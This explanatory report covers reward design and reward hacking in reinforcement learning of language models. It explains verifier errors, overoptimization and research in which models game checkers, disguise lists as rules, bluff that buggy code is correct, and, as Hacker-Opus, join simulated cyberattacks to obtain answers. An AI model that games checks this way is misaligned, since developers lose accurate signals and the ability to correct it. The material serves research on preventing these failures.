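People who can't write a correct reward may still be able to say which of two outcomes is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such judgements into a measure called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of examples of behaviour, the reward function ranks the same set by total reward, and the coefficient compares the two orders. When there are no ties, it is

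(P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree and Q the number on which they disagree.

In their example, a successful drive earns 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A gamble with a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of a crash earns 4 on average, so the reward function ranks it above staying parked, whereas a person would probably prefer to park. The four options make six pairs, and the two rankings disagree only on that one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

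With this measure, a designer can detect an error in the reward function before training starts, but can't tell how serious it is, because the measure counts every reversed pair equally. A reward function that rates a one-in-ten chance of a crash as acceptable could get exactly the same score as one that ranks two nearly identical parking manoeuvres in the wrong order.

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who chose between pairs of reward functions for the hungry and thirsty agent. The participants picked the one that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the reward functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. Seeing the coefficient also lowered their average rating of the mental workload from 3.19 to 1.96 on a seven-point scale. They seemed to work faster with it too, but the difference was not statistically significant,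 and the recorded times left out the time needed to rank the examples.

This is encouraging for a small study, but the participants chose rewards rather than writing them. The expert's ranking came from the task's own score, so it had none of the mistakes and changes of mind that real people would bring. It covered 12 examples, which was enough in this tiny world to agree closely with a test on 1,200. A perfect coefficient would mean that the reward and the person agreed about those examples, but the unhackability theorem requires them to agree about every policy, including ones no designer has thought to show anyone.

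*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that searches for environments likely to expose faults in a driving reward, so designers don't have to wait to come across them. One of the most useful environments was a nearly empty road with two other cars, which looked easy but caused a crash. In tests with a simulated designer, the method recovered better rewards than choosing environments at random or by apparent difficulty.

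*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) instead treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. In an unfamiliar situation, the agent considers several goals that could have led the designer to write that reward, and avoids risky plans. Booth and colleagues' results fit this view, because most of their participants' rewards were right for easy layouts and many were wrong for harder ones. The agent would still need good assumptions about how people make such mistakes.

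### Curiosity and homeostasis

Drives modelled on those of animals can avoid some of the faults of a task score, but they introduce others. A simple curiosity drive rewards an agent for being surprised. If the agent predicts the next value of a pixel as x̂ and the actual value is x, the reward is

r = (x − x̂)²

This pushes the agent towards places it can't yet predict. In an ordinary corridor, its predictions improve and the reward fades, so it moves on. But it can get stuck watching a screen of random static. If each pixel is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and the reward stays at 0.25 per pixel however long the agent watches.

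This "noisy TV" problem is a form of reward hacking that requires no intelligence. The designer wanted the agent to learn but rewarded surprise, which is only a proxy for learning. One fix is to reward the fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. The agent then gets no reward for watching static, because its prediction error doesn't fall. This fix doesn't help with Byrnes's cloud-watching agent, because clouds contain real patterns to learn.

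A homeostatic drive rewards an agent for keeping some quantity, such as energy or temperature, close to a target. Keramati and Gutkin developed a theory of animal reward along these lines. In simplified form, let hₜ be the agent's energy at time t and h* the target. The deviation and the reward are

Dₜ = |h* − hₜ|

rₜ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

Suppose an agent's target energy level is 100 units and a meal adds 20. At 60 units, the agent earns a reward of 20 by eating, because its deviation from the target falls from 40 to 20. At 95 units, the same meal takes it to 115, and it loses 10 because its deviation rises from 5 to 15. This reward gives the agent no reason to collect food without limit, whereas a reward for a bank balance or a count of paperclips would.

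Discounting makes the drive favour steady control. If γ is below 1, adding up the discounted rewards gives

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it gets the most reward by keeping its later deviations small. If γ were 1, the intermediate terms would cancel, and an agent could starve for a while without reducing its total reward, as long as it recovered by the end.

A limited drive removes one reason to acquire more and more of something, but an agent might still hoard food or seize a farm to make future shortages less likely. It could also tamper with the gauge that reports its energy level. The rats that pressed a pedal when they needed nothing had working appetites, but these didn't protect them from a current that rewarded them regardless of need. A limited drive is safer than an unlimited one only while the agent's readings of its own state stay accurate.

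### Evolution's tests and an engineer's

No engineer can match the way evolution tested drives. It selected them by their results over whole lives, in enormous numbers of animals, and nobody had to write down which results counted. Mathewson describes evolution as an outer loop that builds the reward function, which the individual inside the loop cannot change. The 2009 search worked on the same principle and found a reward that a person would probably not have written. Human social drives have therefore been tested for far longer than any drive an engineer could invent.

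However, evolution selected these drives for reproduction, so kindness lasted only where it helped reproduction or did it no harm. The drives also evolved alongside a particular learner. If a small change to the discount factor can change how rewards rank in a grid world, engineers can't assume that a human drive will work in an artificial brain with different learning rates, a different body and no childhood. Grid-world results may not carry over to brains, but the difference between the learners would also be much larger.

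These drives also evolved in people who lived among rough equals and needed one another. An AGI might be able to copy itself, edit its own reward function and do without human help. No human ancestor could do any of these things, so natural selection could not remove drives that would fail under those conditions. The conquest of the Americas suggests that the drives can fail even between humans when power is much less equal.

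Evolution's record is most useful as a source of candidate drives. Sympathy is a better starting point than an untested formula because it demonstrably works in many people much of the time. But the record doesn't show how strong an engineer should make the drive, whom it should cover, or whether it would still work in a different kind of learner. The engineer would have to test all of that on agents that may behave well only while they are weak.

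Engineers could instead run an evolutionary search for rewards in a simulation. Mathewson thinks this could work but might take a long time, and asks where the standard of fitness would come from. Natural selection didn't need anyone to supply one, but an engineer who wanted kind agents would have to write a score for kindness to determine which rewards the search keeps. Agents could then evolve to exploit the faults in that score.

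## Training experiments with verifiers

Researchers can compare reward functions in language models much as they did in grid worlds, by training copies of the same model against different verifiers while keeping everything else the same. Most of these experiments use small models, with half a billion to seven billion parameters.

### One round of training

Most RLVR systems use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) or a close variant of it. In each round, the model writes several answers to the same problem. A verifier checks each answer and returns a reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The algorithm then converts the reward rᵢ of each answer into an advantage:

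Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Finally, it adjusts the model's weights to make answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose the model writes eight answers. Two are correct, one is wrong but passes the verifier, and five fail. Passing answers get a reward of 1 and failing answers get 0, so the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each passing answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484, which is about +1.29, and each failing answer gets about −0.77. The algorithm therefore reinforces the false positive as strongly as each correct answer.

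On a harder problem, the false positive might be the only answer that passes. The mean would then be 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.331, so the wrong answer would get an advantage of about +2.65, twice as large as before. If all eight answers passed, every advantage would be 0 and the model would learn nothing from the problem, whether the answers were right or wrong.

RLVR became popular after DeepSeek used it to train its 2025 reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) credits DeepSeek with showing that GRPO could produce strong reasoning from rewards for mathematics and code, with less risk of reward hacking than learned reward models carry. A learned model has many unintended weaknesses that an agent can exploit, while a rule that compares a number with an answer key has few.

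Even simple rules make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors. Programs that compare mathematical answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. In one audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5% were correct, and these were usually rejected because of differences in language, format or notation. Unit tests tend to make the opposite error, accepting programs that fail on untested inputs. Even Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, guarantees only that a proof establishes its formal statement, not that the statement expresses the problem its author intended.

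### Errors that average out

Some errors do surprisingly little harm. Let u be the chance that a verifier passes a wrong answer and v the chance that it fails a correct one, and suppose that both errors happen at random. A correct answer then earns 1 − v on average and a wrong answer earns u. The difference between them is

J = (1 − v) − u = 1 − u − v

If u and v are both 0.2, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The difference, J, is 0.6 instead of 1, so the model learns more slowly but still learns to favour correct answers. If J is 0, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if J is negative, training favours wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, Rad and colleagues found this pattern in experiments on code, although false positives did more damage than false negatives at the same J.

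Some models still learn well when many rewards are randomly wrong. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment by Lv and colleagues that reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which reduces J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were reversed. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, the best score stayed within 2 points of normal training when the rewards of up to 15% of groups were reversed.

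This tolerance varies, though. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although J was still 0.4. Reversing the rewards for 10% of individual answers, rather than for whole groups, lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Training reached a best score of 0.704 with a small language model as the checker and 0.871 with a larger one. "Good enough" is therefore a fair description of verifiers with mild random noise, but not of every verifier that uses little compute.

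Designers who know the verifier's error rates can also correct for them by replacing each observed reward r with (r − u)/(1 − u − v), where u is the share of wrong answers that pass and v is the share of correct answers that fail. If both rates are 0.2, a pass counts as 1.33 and a failure as −0.33. Correct answers then earn 1 on average and wrong answers 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents two corrections based on this model of verifier error. Both improved reasoning under artificial noise and with real imperfect verifiers.

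But the simple correction gives every pass the same new value, so it can't separate a wrong answer that passed from a correct one. It works because a wrong answer that passes by chance will probably fail next time, so the errors average out. This doesn't happen if the verifier accepts the same wrong answer every time.

### Errors that a model can repeat

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this difference directly. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to add and subtract decimal numbers. With an exact verifier, both models improved from about 20% to about 90% correct. The researchers then deliberately added errors to the verifier, so they could still compute which answers were right.

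Random errors and repeatable false negatives delayed learning but had little effect on the final result. The model could learn to avoid the repeatable false negatives. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo filled its answers with repeated words that caused the language detector to misclassify them. Both then learned arithmetic.

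Repeatable false positives did much more harm. One faulty verifier passed any answer that contained the word "Certainly". Gupta and Joshi report that the model learned to open with that word and mostly kept reasoning correctly, but its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the required word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with an exact verifier. The model had learned to write text that looked like Python code and then make up its output.

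To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues measured how good the answers containing a trigger were to begin with. For a trigger t, let Sₜ be the set of answers that contain it, and let A*ᵢ be the advantage that an exact verifier would have given answer i. Their measure is the average

C(t) = (1/|Sₜ|) Σ A*ᵢ, over the answers in Sₜ

If C(t) is positive, the trigger tends to appear in good answers, and rewarding it usually leads to a plateau. If C(t) is negative and the trigger is already common, rewarding it reinforces bad answers until the model loses the ability to do the task. A rare trigger with a negative C(t) tends to disappear, because correct answers receive reward more often and displace it.

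A verifier's error rate before training is a poor predictor of the damage it will do. Egashira and colleagues tested a faulty verifier that accepted any answer within a certain distance of the truth, above or below. They then made it stricter, so that it accepted near misses on one side only. The stricter verifier made fewer errors at the start but produced worse models, probably because it trained them to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

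Using an exact verifier in one of every ten training steps mostly repaired the plateaus, but preventing a collapse required using it in half the steps. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then passed everything, so it provided no useful signal, and the models learned from the exact verifier instead. A designer could apply this remedy wherever reliable checks are available but can be run only some of the time.

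### Lists instead of rules

Egashira and colleagues planted their errors, but *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a fault that an engineer might easily leave in by accident. In each puzzle, the model is given several trains, some going east and some west, and has to find a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it carries a red car". The verifier applies the model's rule to the same trains and checks whether it gives the right directions. A model can therefore pass without finding any rule, by writing that train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west, and so on.

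To detect this, the researchers rename every train and car, leave colours and other properties unchanged, and apply the model's answer to the renamed puzzle. A real rule still works, but a list of names fails because the old names are gone.

They then trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one with rewards from the original verifier and the other with rewards from the version that renames the trains. The maximum reward was 10. With the original verifier, the reward and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward kept rising while the score levelled off, and by the end the reward was about 3.5 points higher. With the renaming verifier, the gap stayed near zero.

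This is strong evidence that the verifier caused the shortcut, though it comes from one model and one kind of puzzle. The repair was also easy and complete, an advantage verifiers have over most other reward sources. A few lines of code may close a loophole once someone understands it. But someone has to notice it first, and Helff and colleagues found that some models disguised their lists as rules by using variables and logical symbols.

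They also tested existing models on 1,000 puzzles. For the 250 hardest, the table gives the number of shortcuts and the share of puzzles each model solved with a real rule.

| Model | Shortcuts on the 250 hardest puzzles | Solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 184 | 3% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 7 | 2% |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 1% |

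None of the models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR took shortcuts, though the researchers had to guess how OpenAI trained its models. Olmo-3, which was trained with RLVR, also took none, but Olmo-3.1, which had more of the same training, took 13 shortcuts across all the puzzles. RLVR therefore seems to make this shortcut possible but not certain.

Greater ability can reduce gaming or increase it. GPT-5, the strongest of these models, rarely needed the shortcut because it could often find the rule. GPT-5 Mini, however, took the shortcut more often when it had more thinking time, with no cases at low effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. A stronger agent is better at finding loopholes, but it gains no extra reward from using one on a problem it can solve honestly.

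### Ordinary tests with ordinary holes

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied how existing faults in MBPP, a widely used set of programming tests, affect training. MBPP has about three tests per problem, and an extended version has about a hundred. Zhang trained copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, with eight answers per group. Some copies were rewarded using the original tests and others using the extended ones. Zhang fixed the main comparison in advance, including a margin of 1.5 percentage points below which the harm would count as small.

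The copies trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On new problems scored with the extended tests, they did 0.20 points worse, with an upper limit of 0.75 points on the difference. The leaky tests inflated the reward without measurably harming the model's ability.

Only some of the extra reward went to wrong programs, because the extended tests had faults too. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded answers that the extended tests rejected and found that 47.57% were wrong. The estimate had been 68.84% under an earlier set of rules that excused fewer faults in the tests. Even at the lower figure, training rewarded more than 1,300 wrong answers.

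In Zhang's experiment, false positives were the only passing answers in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, so all the positive advantage in those groups went to programs that the extended tests rejected. Yet the share of false positives among rewarded answers stayed flat throughout training. The untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake, and in the problem area with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong answers were different programs.

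Zhang's result is probably so much milder than Helff and colleagues' because the model had no general method for causing verifier errors. In Helff and colleagues' experiment, listing the trains works on every puzzle, so each success makes the next more likely. Zhang's verifier made the same error every time it saw a given wrong program, but a program that happens to pass three weak tests is useless on other problems. Two other small models gave similar results, with wrong programs making up 45% and 63% of the apparent false positives.

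Zhang draws no conclusions about larger models or longer training. A more capable model might work out which inputs weak tests tend to omit, and could then game such tests across tasks.

Before training, Zhang also ran an audit that needed little compute. It sampled 16 answers per problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. These counts predicted quite accurately which problems would reward false positives, with a rank correlation of 0.80. On problems the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded answers were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. However, the audit couldn't predict whether rewarding false positives would harm the model.

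### What a training record cannot reveal

Developers who have no better set of tests see only the verifier's results. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that these results are not enough to detect reward hacking. Suppose that every accepted answer is correct in one case and half of them are wrong in another. If the verifier accepts the same answers in both cases, the training program produces identical records, including every reward and weight update, so no monitor that uses only those records can distinguish the two.

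By the same argument, no general method can reduce the errors using only the verifier's results. Any such adjustment that makes wrong answers less likely in one case would make correct answers less likely in another case that looks identical. Developers need outside information about which answers are right, such as a person's judgement or a stronger test.

Moya and colleagues also derive when hacking grows. Let p be the share of answers that the verifier accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every correct answer, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). Suppose p rises from 0.6 to 0.7 while q rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The reward has gone up, but correct answers have fallen from 42% to 35%. In general, correctness falls whenever

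p × (rate of increase in q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase in p)

Reward hacking can reinforce itself, because wrong answers influence the next update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers. In a simple simulation, a model became more accurate as its reward rose when 10% of its accepted answers were wrong at the start. When 30% were wrong, the model improved and then got worse, and when 50% were wrong, it got worse from the beginning.

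Moya and colleagues then trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits of each answer. Each prompt included a hint in which only the last two digits were correct, so the model could pass by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to new problems, but only 2.2% were correct.

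In other runs, the researchers audited accepted answers for correctness and adjusted the training updates to make the wrong answers they found less likely. They removed any part of this adjustment that would slow the rise in total acceptance. If wrong answers become less likely and total acceptance still rises as fast, correct answers must account for more of it. Correctness reached 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter.

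The experiment made hacking unusually easy because the model had practised copying the hint before reinforcement learning began. The 2.2% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary training would fail this badly. The success with partial audits is more useful to a designer, but it also depends on the task, which had only one form of cheating. Auditing a quarter of the answers would find many examples of a common trick but might miss a rare one. The auditors must also be able to recognise a correct answer, which people cannot do in the cases Byrnes worries about most.

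### Seven ways to degrade a verifier

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, looked for properties of a verifier that predict how training will go wrong. Their model has to explain why an access-control system allowed or blocked a request. For example, a rule might block a request because of its target and the user's role, regardless of its other features. The systems had only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered in each one. This let the researchers score explanations perfectly, and they compared that scoring with seven kinds of degraded verifier.

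Before training, the researchers measured each verifier's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, counting a tie as half an error. This resembles the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which also counts the pairs that a reward ranks in the wrong order. They then trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps, starting from a true score of 0.731.

| What the verifier rewards | Selection error | True score after training |
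|---|---|---|
| The features that matter, with a penalty for extras | 0 | 0.871 |
| The right group of features, without telling them apart | 0.030 | 0.81–0.84 |
| Naming the features that matter, with no penalty for extras | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Naming features that are enough to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667 |
| The right decision, whatever the explanation | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The model learned to pad its explanations when trained with either of the two verifiers that ignored extra features. It might cite eight features when three had settled the decision. By the end of training, the verifier that checked whether the cited features settled the decision gave an average score of 0.940, although the true score had fallen to 0.667.

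The verifier that checked only the decision had the highest selection error in the table but did less damage. The model got nearly every decision right from the start, so all the answers in a group usually earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps provided no learning signal. The degraded verifiers that did no harm in this setting included a language-model judge.

Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that designers should check whether a verifier gives too much credit for something the model can easily do more of, and whether its rewards will soon be identical. A short audit and a trial run are enough to check both. The verifier that rewarded sufficient features lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs with changed models, software and settings. The drop exceeded two standard errors in seven of them, but its size varied too much to predict. The task is also unusual in having an exact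 score, which designers would need to measure selection error properly on other tasks.

### When bluffing pays

Some verifiers can confirm one kind of answer but not its opposite. A test can confirm a model's claim that a program has a bug if the model supplies an input that makes the program fail, but no finite set of tests can prove a claim that the program is correct. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies when this imbalance teaches a model to bluff by calling buggy programs correct.

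Suppose "correct" always earns b on a buggy program because the tests miss the bug, while reporting the bug earns r if the model's example works. If the example works with probability p, an honest attempt earns pr on average. GRPO reinforces whichever response earns more than the group average, so honesty should survive if

pr/b > 1

One model, a three-billion-parameter Qwen coder, found a working example in 73.5% of its attempts, so the reward for a confirmed bug would have to be at least 1.36 times the reward for "correct". The rule worked well as a safe limit in seven experimental conditions, which covered code, logic puzzles and the choice between answering a mathematics problem and saying "I don't know". No run that started above the limit ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time.

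Some runs slightly below the limit also stayed honest, because practice made the model's attempts succeed more often. To test that explanation, Bottman and Oblomkov compared the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random. The lottery gave the same average reward at the start but, unlike the checker, didn't reward improvement. On one set of logic puzzles with pr/b at 0.95, honesty in all four models trained with the checker dipped and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, while every model trained with the lottery collapsed into bluffing.

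Raising the reward for honesty far enough causes a different error. When pr/b was 3, two code models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Calculations made before training put the start of this problem at a pr/b of about 2.2. If pr/b had to stay between about 1 and 2.2 more widely, no single pair of rewards would suit tasks of very different difficulty. For a task with a success rate of 0.7, r/b would have to lie between about 1.4 and 3.1, but for a success rate of 0.1, between 10 and 22.

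Bottman and Oblomkov suggest rewarding the model generously at first and reducing the reward once it has improved. This kept three models at least 67% honest on the harder logic puzzles, at a reward ratio that otherwise led to heavy bluffing.

These small-scale results support Byrnes's argument about undetected lies. The models learned to bluff because bluffing was rewarded, which required no prior intention to deceive. But adjusting the reward fixed the problem without detecting any bluffs, which is encouraging for tasks where an honest attempt has a reasonable chance of success. On one set of puzzles, a simple reading of the model's internal activity could still distinguish the truth from the bluff after honesty had collapsed, so such readings could have provided useful information for a reward.

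### From cheating on tests to other misconduct

A model that learns to fool a verifier might cheat only on tests, or it might begin to behave badly elsewhere. Researchers call this spread of bad behavior emergent misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that Betley and colleagues described it in 2025 after training models to imitate examples of insecure code, without reinforcement learning. The models then gave malicious advice and claimed that humans should be enslaved.

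Later in 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported the same kind of spread from reward hacking in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) summarise the result in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Anthropic trained models on coding tasks from its production systems, and models that discovered ways to cheat then showed misaligned behaviour unrelated to those tasks. The reward did not score conduct outside programming, so the change must have come from how the models generalised.

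Anthropic had helped its models find the exploits by training them on synthetic documents or putting hints in the prompt. This leaves open whether reinforcement learning alone would have the same effect. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning and sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments. It didn't become broadly misaligned, and its bad behaviour was mostly limited to seeking reward where it was easy to get.

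Reward seeking can lead to serious misbehaviour. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers trained a model called Hacker-Opus to reward hack, then placed it in simulations of recent cyberattacks by AI agents. It joined the attack in every simulation, in one case to obtain an answer key. The version without this training never made an unauthorised attack. The researchers tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor for such incidents.

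An agent that had learned to get a high score by any available means could attack a computer that held the answers, much as it would edit a test file, so this result doesn't require a general tendency toward wrongdoing. This explanation would also fit the milder RL-only result, since the motive is the same and only the opportunity is more dangerous. It would not account for the unrelated misconduct in Anthropic's 2025 study, where the documents and hints may have taught the models to see themselves as cheats.

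Hacker-Opus also looked almost normal in standard behavioural tests. A developer who relied on those tests might miss the problem, which makes it harder to train a model, observe its behaviour and correct it in the usual way.

Some faulty verifiers may not carry this risk. Zhang's models wrote programs that looked like honest attempts and happened to pass, and Zhang notes that such errors don't carry the meaning of cheating, which seems to drive emergent misalignment. If that is right, a verifier that rewards honest mistakes mainly wastes training, while one that rewards deliberate tampering could also change the model's character. Nobody has yet directly compared the two kinds of error.

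### Inoculation prompting

One way to stop the spread, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that the exploit is allowed. A model that edits a test after being told it may isn't disobeying, so the reward should not strengthen disobedience. Developers remove the permission when they deploy the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains the method as tying the bad behaviour to a prompt that users will never give.

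Inoculation can keep reward hacking learned in training from carrying over to deployment. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B exploited a loophole in nearly 100% of attempts when the prompt included a special instruction, but the hacking almost disappeared without it. Inoculation doesn't make the verifier harder to fool, though, and a model that cheats on nearly all the problems gets little practice at solving them.

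MacDiarmid and colleagues applied the method to reward hacking in production training. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also used it in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, but that it only partly protects against reward hacking learned by reinforcement. A prompt that resembles the training instruction can bring the bad behaviour back, even if it means the opposite. Some of the benefit may come from training with a fixed prompt, regardless of what it permits.

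Giving the model a general belief that cheating is acceptable doesn't seem to be a substitute. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, then gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model could pass these tests by ending the program before they ran or by copying the expected outputs. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, so permission apparently has to be present when the model cheats, at least in this experiment.

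Developers can also remove opportunities for reward hacking. Anthropic says it has renewed its efforts to fix or withdraw training environments that reward misaligned behaviour, but that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance. Repairing an environment prevents false positives rather than changing what the model learns from them, but engineers can repair only the faults they find.

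## Training experiments with learned reward models and outcome rewards

Verifiers can reward only work that a program can check, which excludes most advice, essays and conversation. For these, designers can reward a model for satisfying a judge or producing a measured result. Most experiments with such rewards use simulated people, because real judgements are expensive and a model that learned to manipulate real users could harm them.

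### From comparisons to scores

A reward model learns from people's choices between two responses to the same prompt. The logistic function 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))) turns its scores r into a predicted probability that people will choose A over B. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, that probability is about 73%. If A scores 3 points higher than B, it is about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average penalty, −log P, where P is the probability the model gave to the choice people made. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if they chose A and 1.31 if they chose B, so surprising choices change the scores most.

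This formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would leave the predictions unchanged. Developers can therefore use a score to compare a response with others, but not to judge whether it is good enough. The comparisons also cover only responses that people have seen. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model towards whatever scores highest, which may be very different from those responses.

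### Too much optimization

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how long a language model can be trained to raise a reward model's score before its answers get worse. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and called its score the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers used the labels to train smaller reward models, or proxies. When they trained a language model against a proxy, the gold reward rose at first and then fell.

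They tracked how far the language model had moved from its starting point with the KL divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the responses the trained model writes. It is 0 if training has changed nothing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward under reinforcement learning followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Take α = 1 and β = 0.5 as an illustration. The true reward peaks at about 1.36 when d is near 2.7, has fallen to about 0.98 when d is 5, and returns to zero near 7.4. At that point the model is no better than before training, and any further training makes it worse. In general, the peak is at e^(α/β − 1) and the return to zero at e^(α/β), so the model loses all its gains by the time d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

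A larger reward model delays the decline but doesn't prevent it. Gao and colleagues could keep α constant across reward model sizes, while β changed smoothly with size. If β were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the true reward would peak at about 1.79, when d is near 4.5. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

Part of the shortfall arises because selecting for high proxy scores favors responses whose errors happen to raise their scores. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Responses that score 4 points above the mean on the proxy will then average only 2 points above the mean in true reward. But the average true reward would still rise with the proxy score, so Gao and colleagues conclude that this kind of noise can't explain the decline.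 Something else must cause it, such as errors that grow as responses become more unusual. Similarly, random errors in the verifier experiments slowed learning, but repeatable errors ruined it.

A language model with six billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, so greater size alone did not make it exploit the reward model more. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point only worked like stopping early, because the model followed the same curve of true reward against KL divergence and stopped sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that the penalty result may be sensitive to their training settings, but it suggests that penalties and early stopping limit how much a model exploits a reward model's faults without correcting those faults.

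Some developers avoid a separate reward model by training the language model directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold reward. Correcting for the tendency to reward longer answers did not remove the decline. The decline therefore comes from optimizing against limited evidence of what people want, with or without a separate reward model.

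### How far more comparisons can help

Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the permitted KL divergence, the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

In a simpler version of the problem, response quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, so the best of m random responses is about σ√(2 log m) better than average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, so developers can't expect to do better than picking the best of those responses, however they use the data.

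Because of the logarithm, the ceiling rises slowly with more data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by a factor of √2, or about 41%. Under the same formula, optimization should stop at a K that grows only as fast as log M, since a smaller K wastes data and a larger one risks overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97–99% of the variation in their results. The proof assumes that nothing can be learned about one response's quality from another's, but real reward models generalize between similar responses. The good fit suggests that this generalization doesn't change the overall shape, at least when another model supplies the preferences.

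### Judges and rubrics

Reward models make errors even before anything is trained against them, and fixed sets of test pairs can measure how often. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers, one good and the other altered to look better than it was. The models scored the good answer higher in 68–84% of pairs on average, where guessing would give 50%. One model did so in only 21% of pairs when the alteration was to remove expressions of uncertainty. A model with 20 billion parameters did worse than several smaller ones in most categories.

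Many developers now use a general language model as the judge instead. Gupta and Joshi report that such judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, answers with no content raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, 14.6% for GPT-4o and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. When a model was trained against a susceptible judge, 94% of its outputs soon became the same empty phrase.

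Retraining the judge on known exploits helps, but only partly. Li and colleagues found that five of ten training runs on a set of mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into blank answers. After they fine-tuned the judge on known exploits, the average number of false positives per run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses they had seen across two datasets recurred. A new search still found exploits that fooled the improved judges 9–31% of the time.

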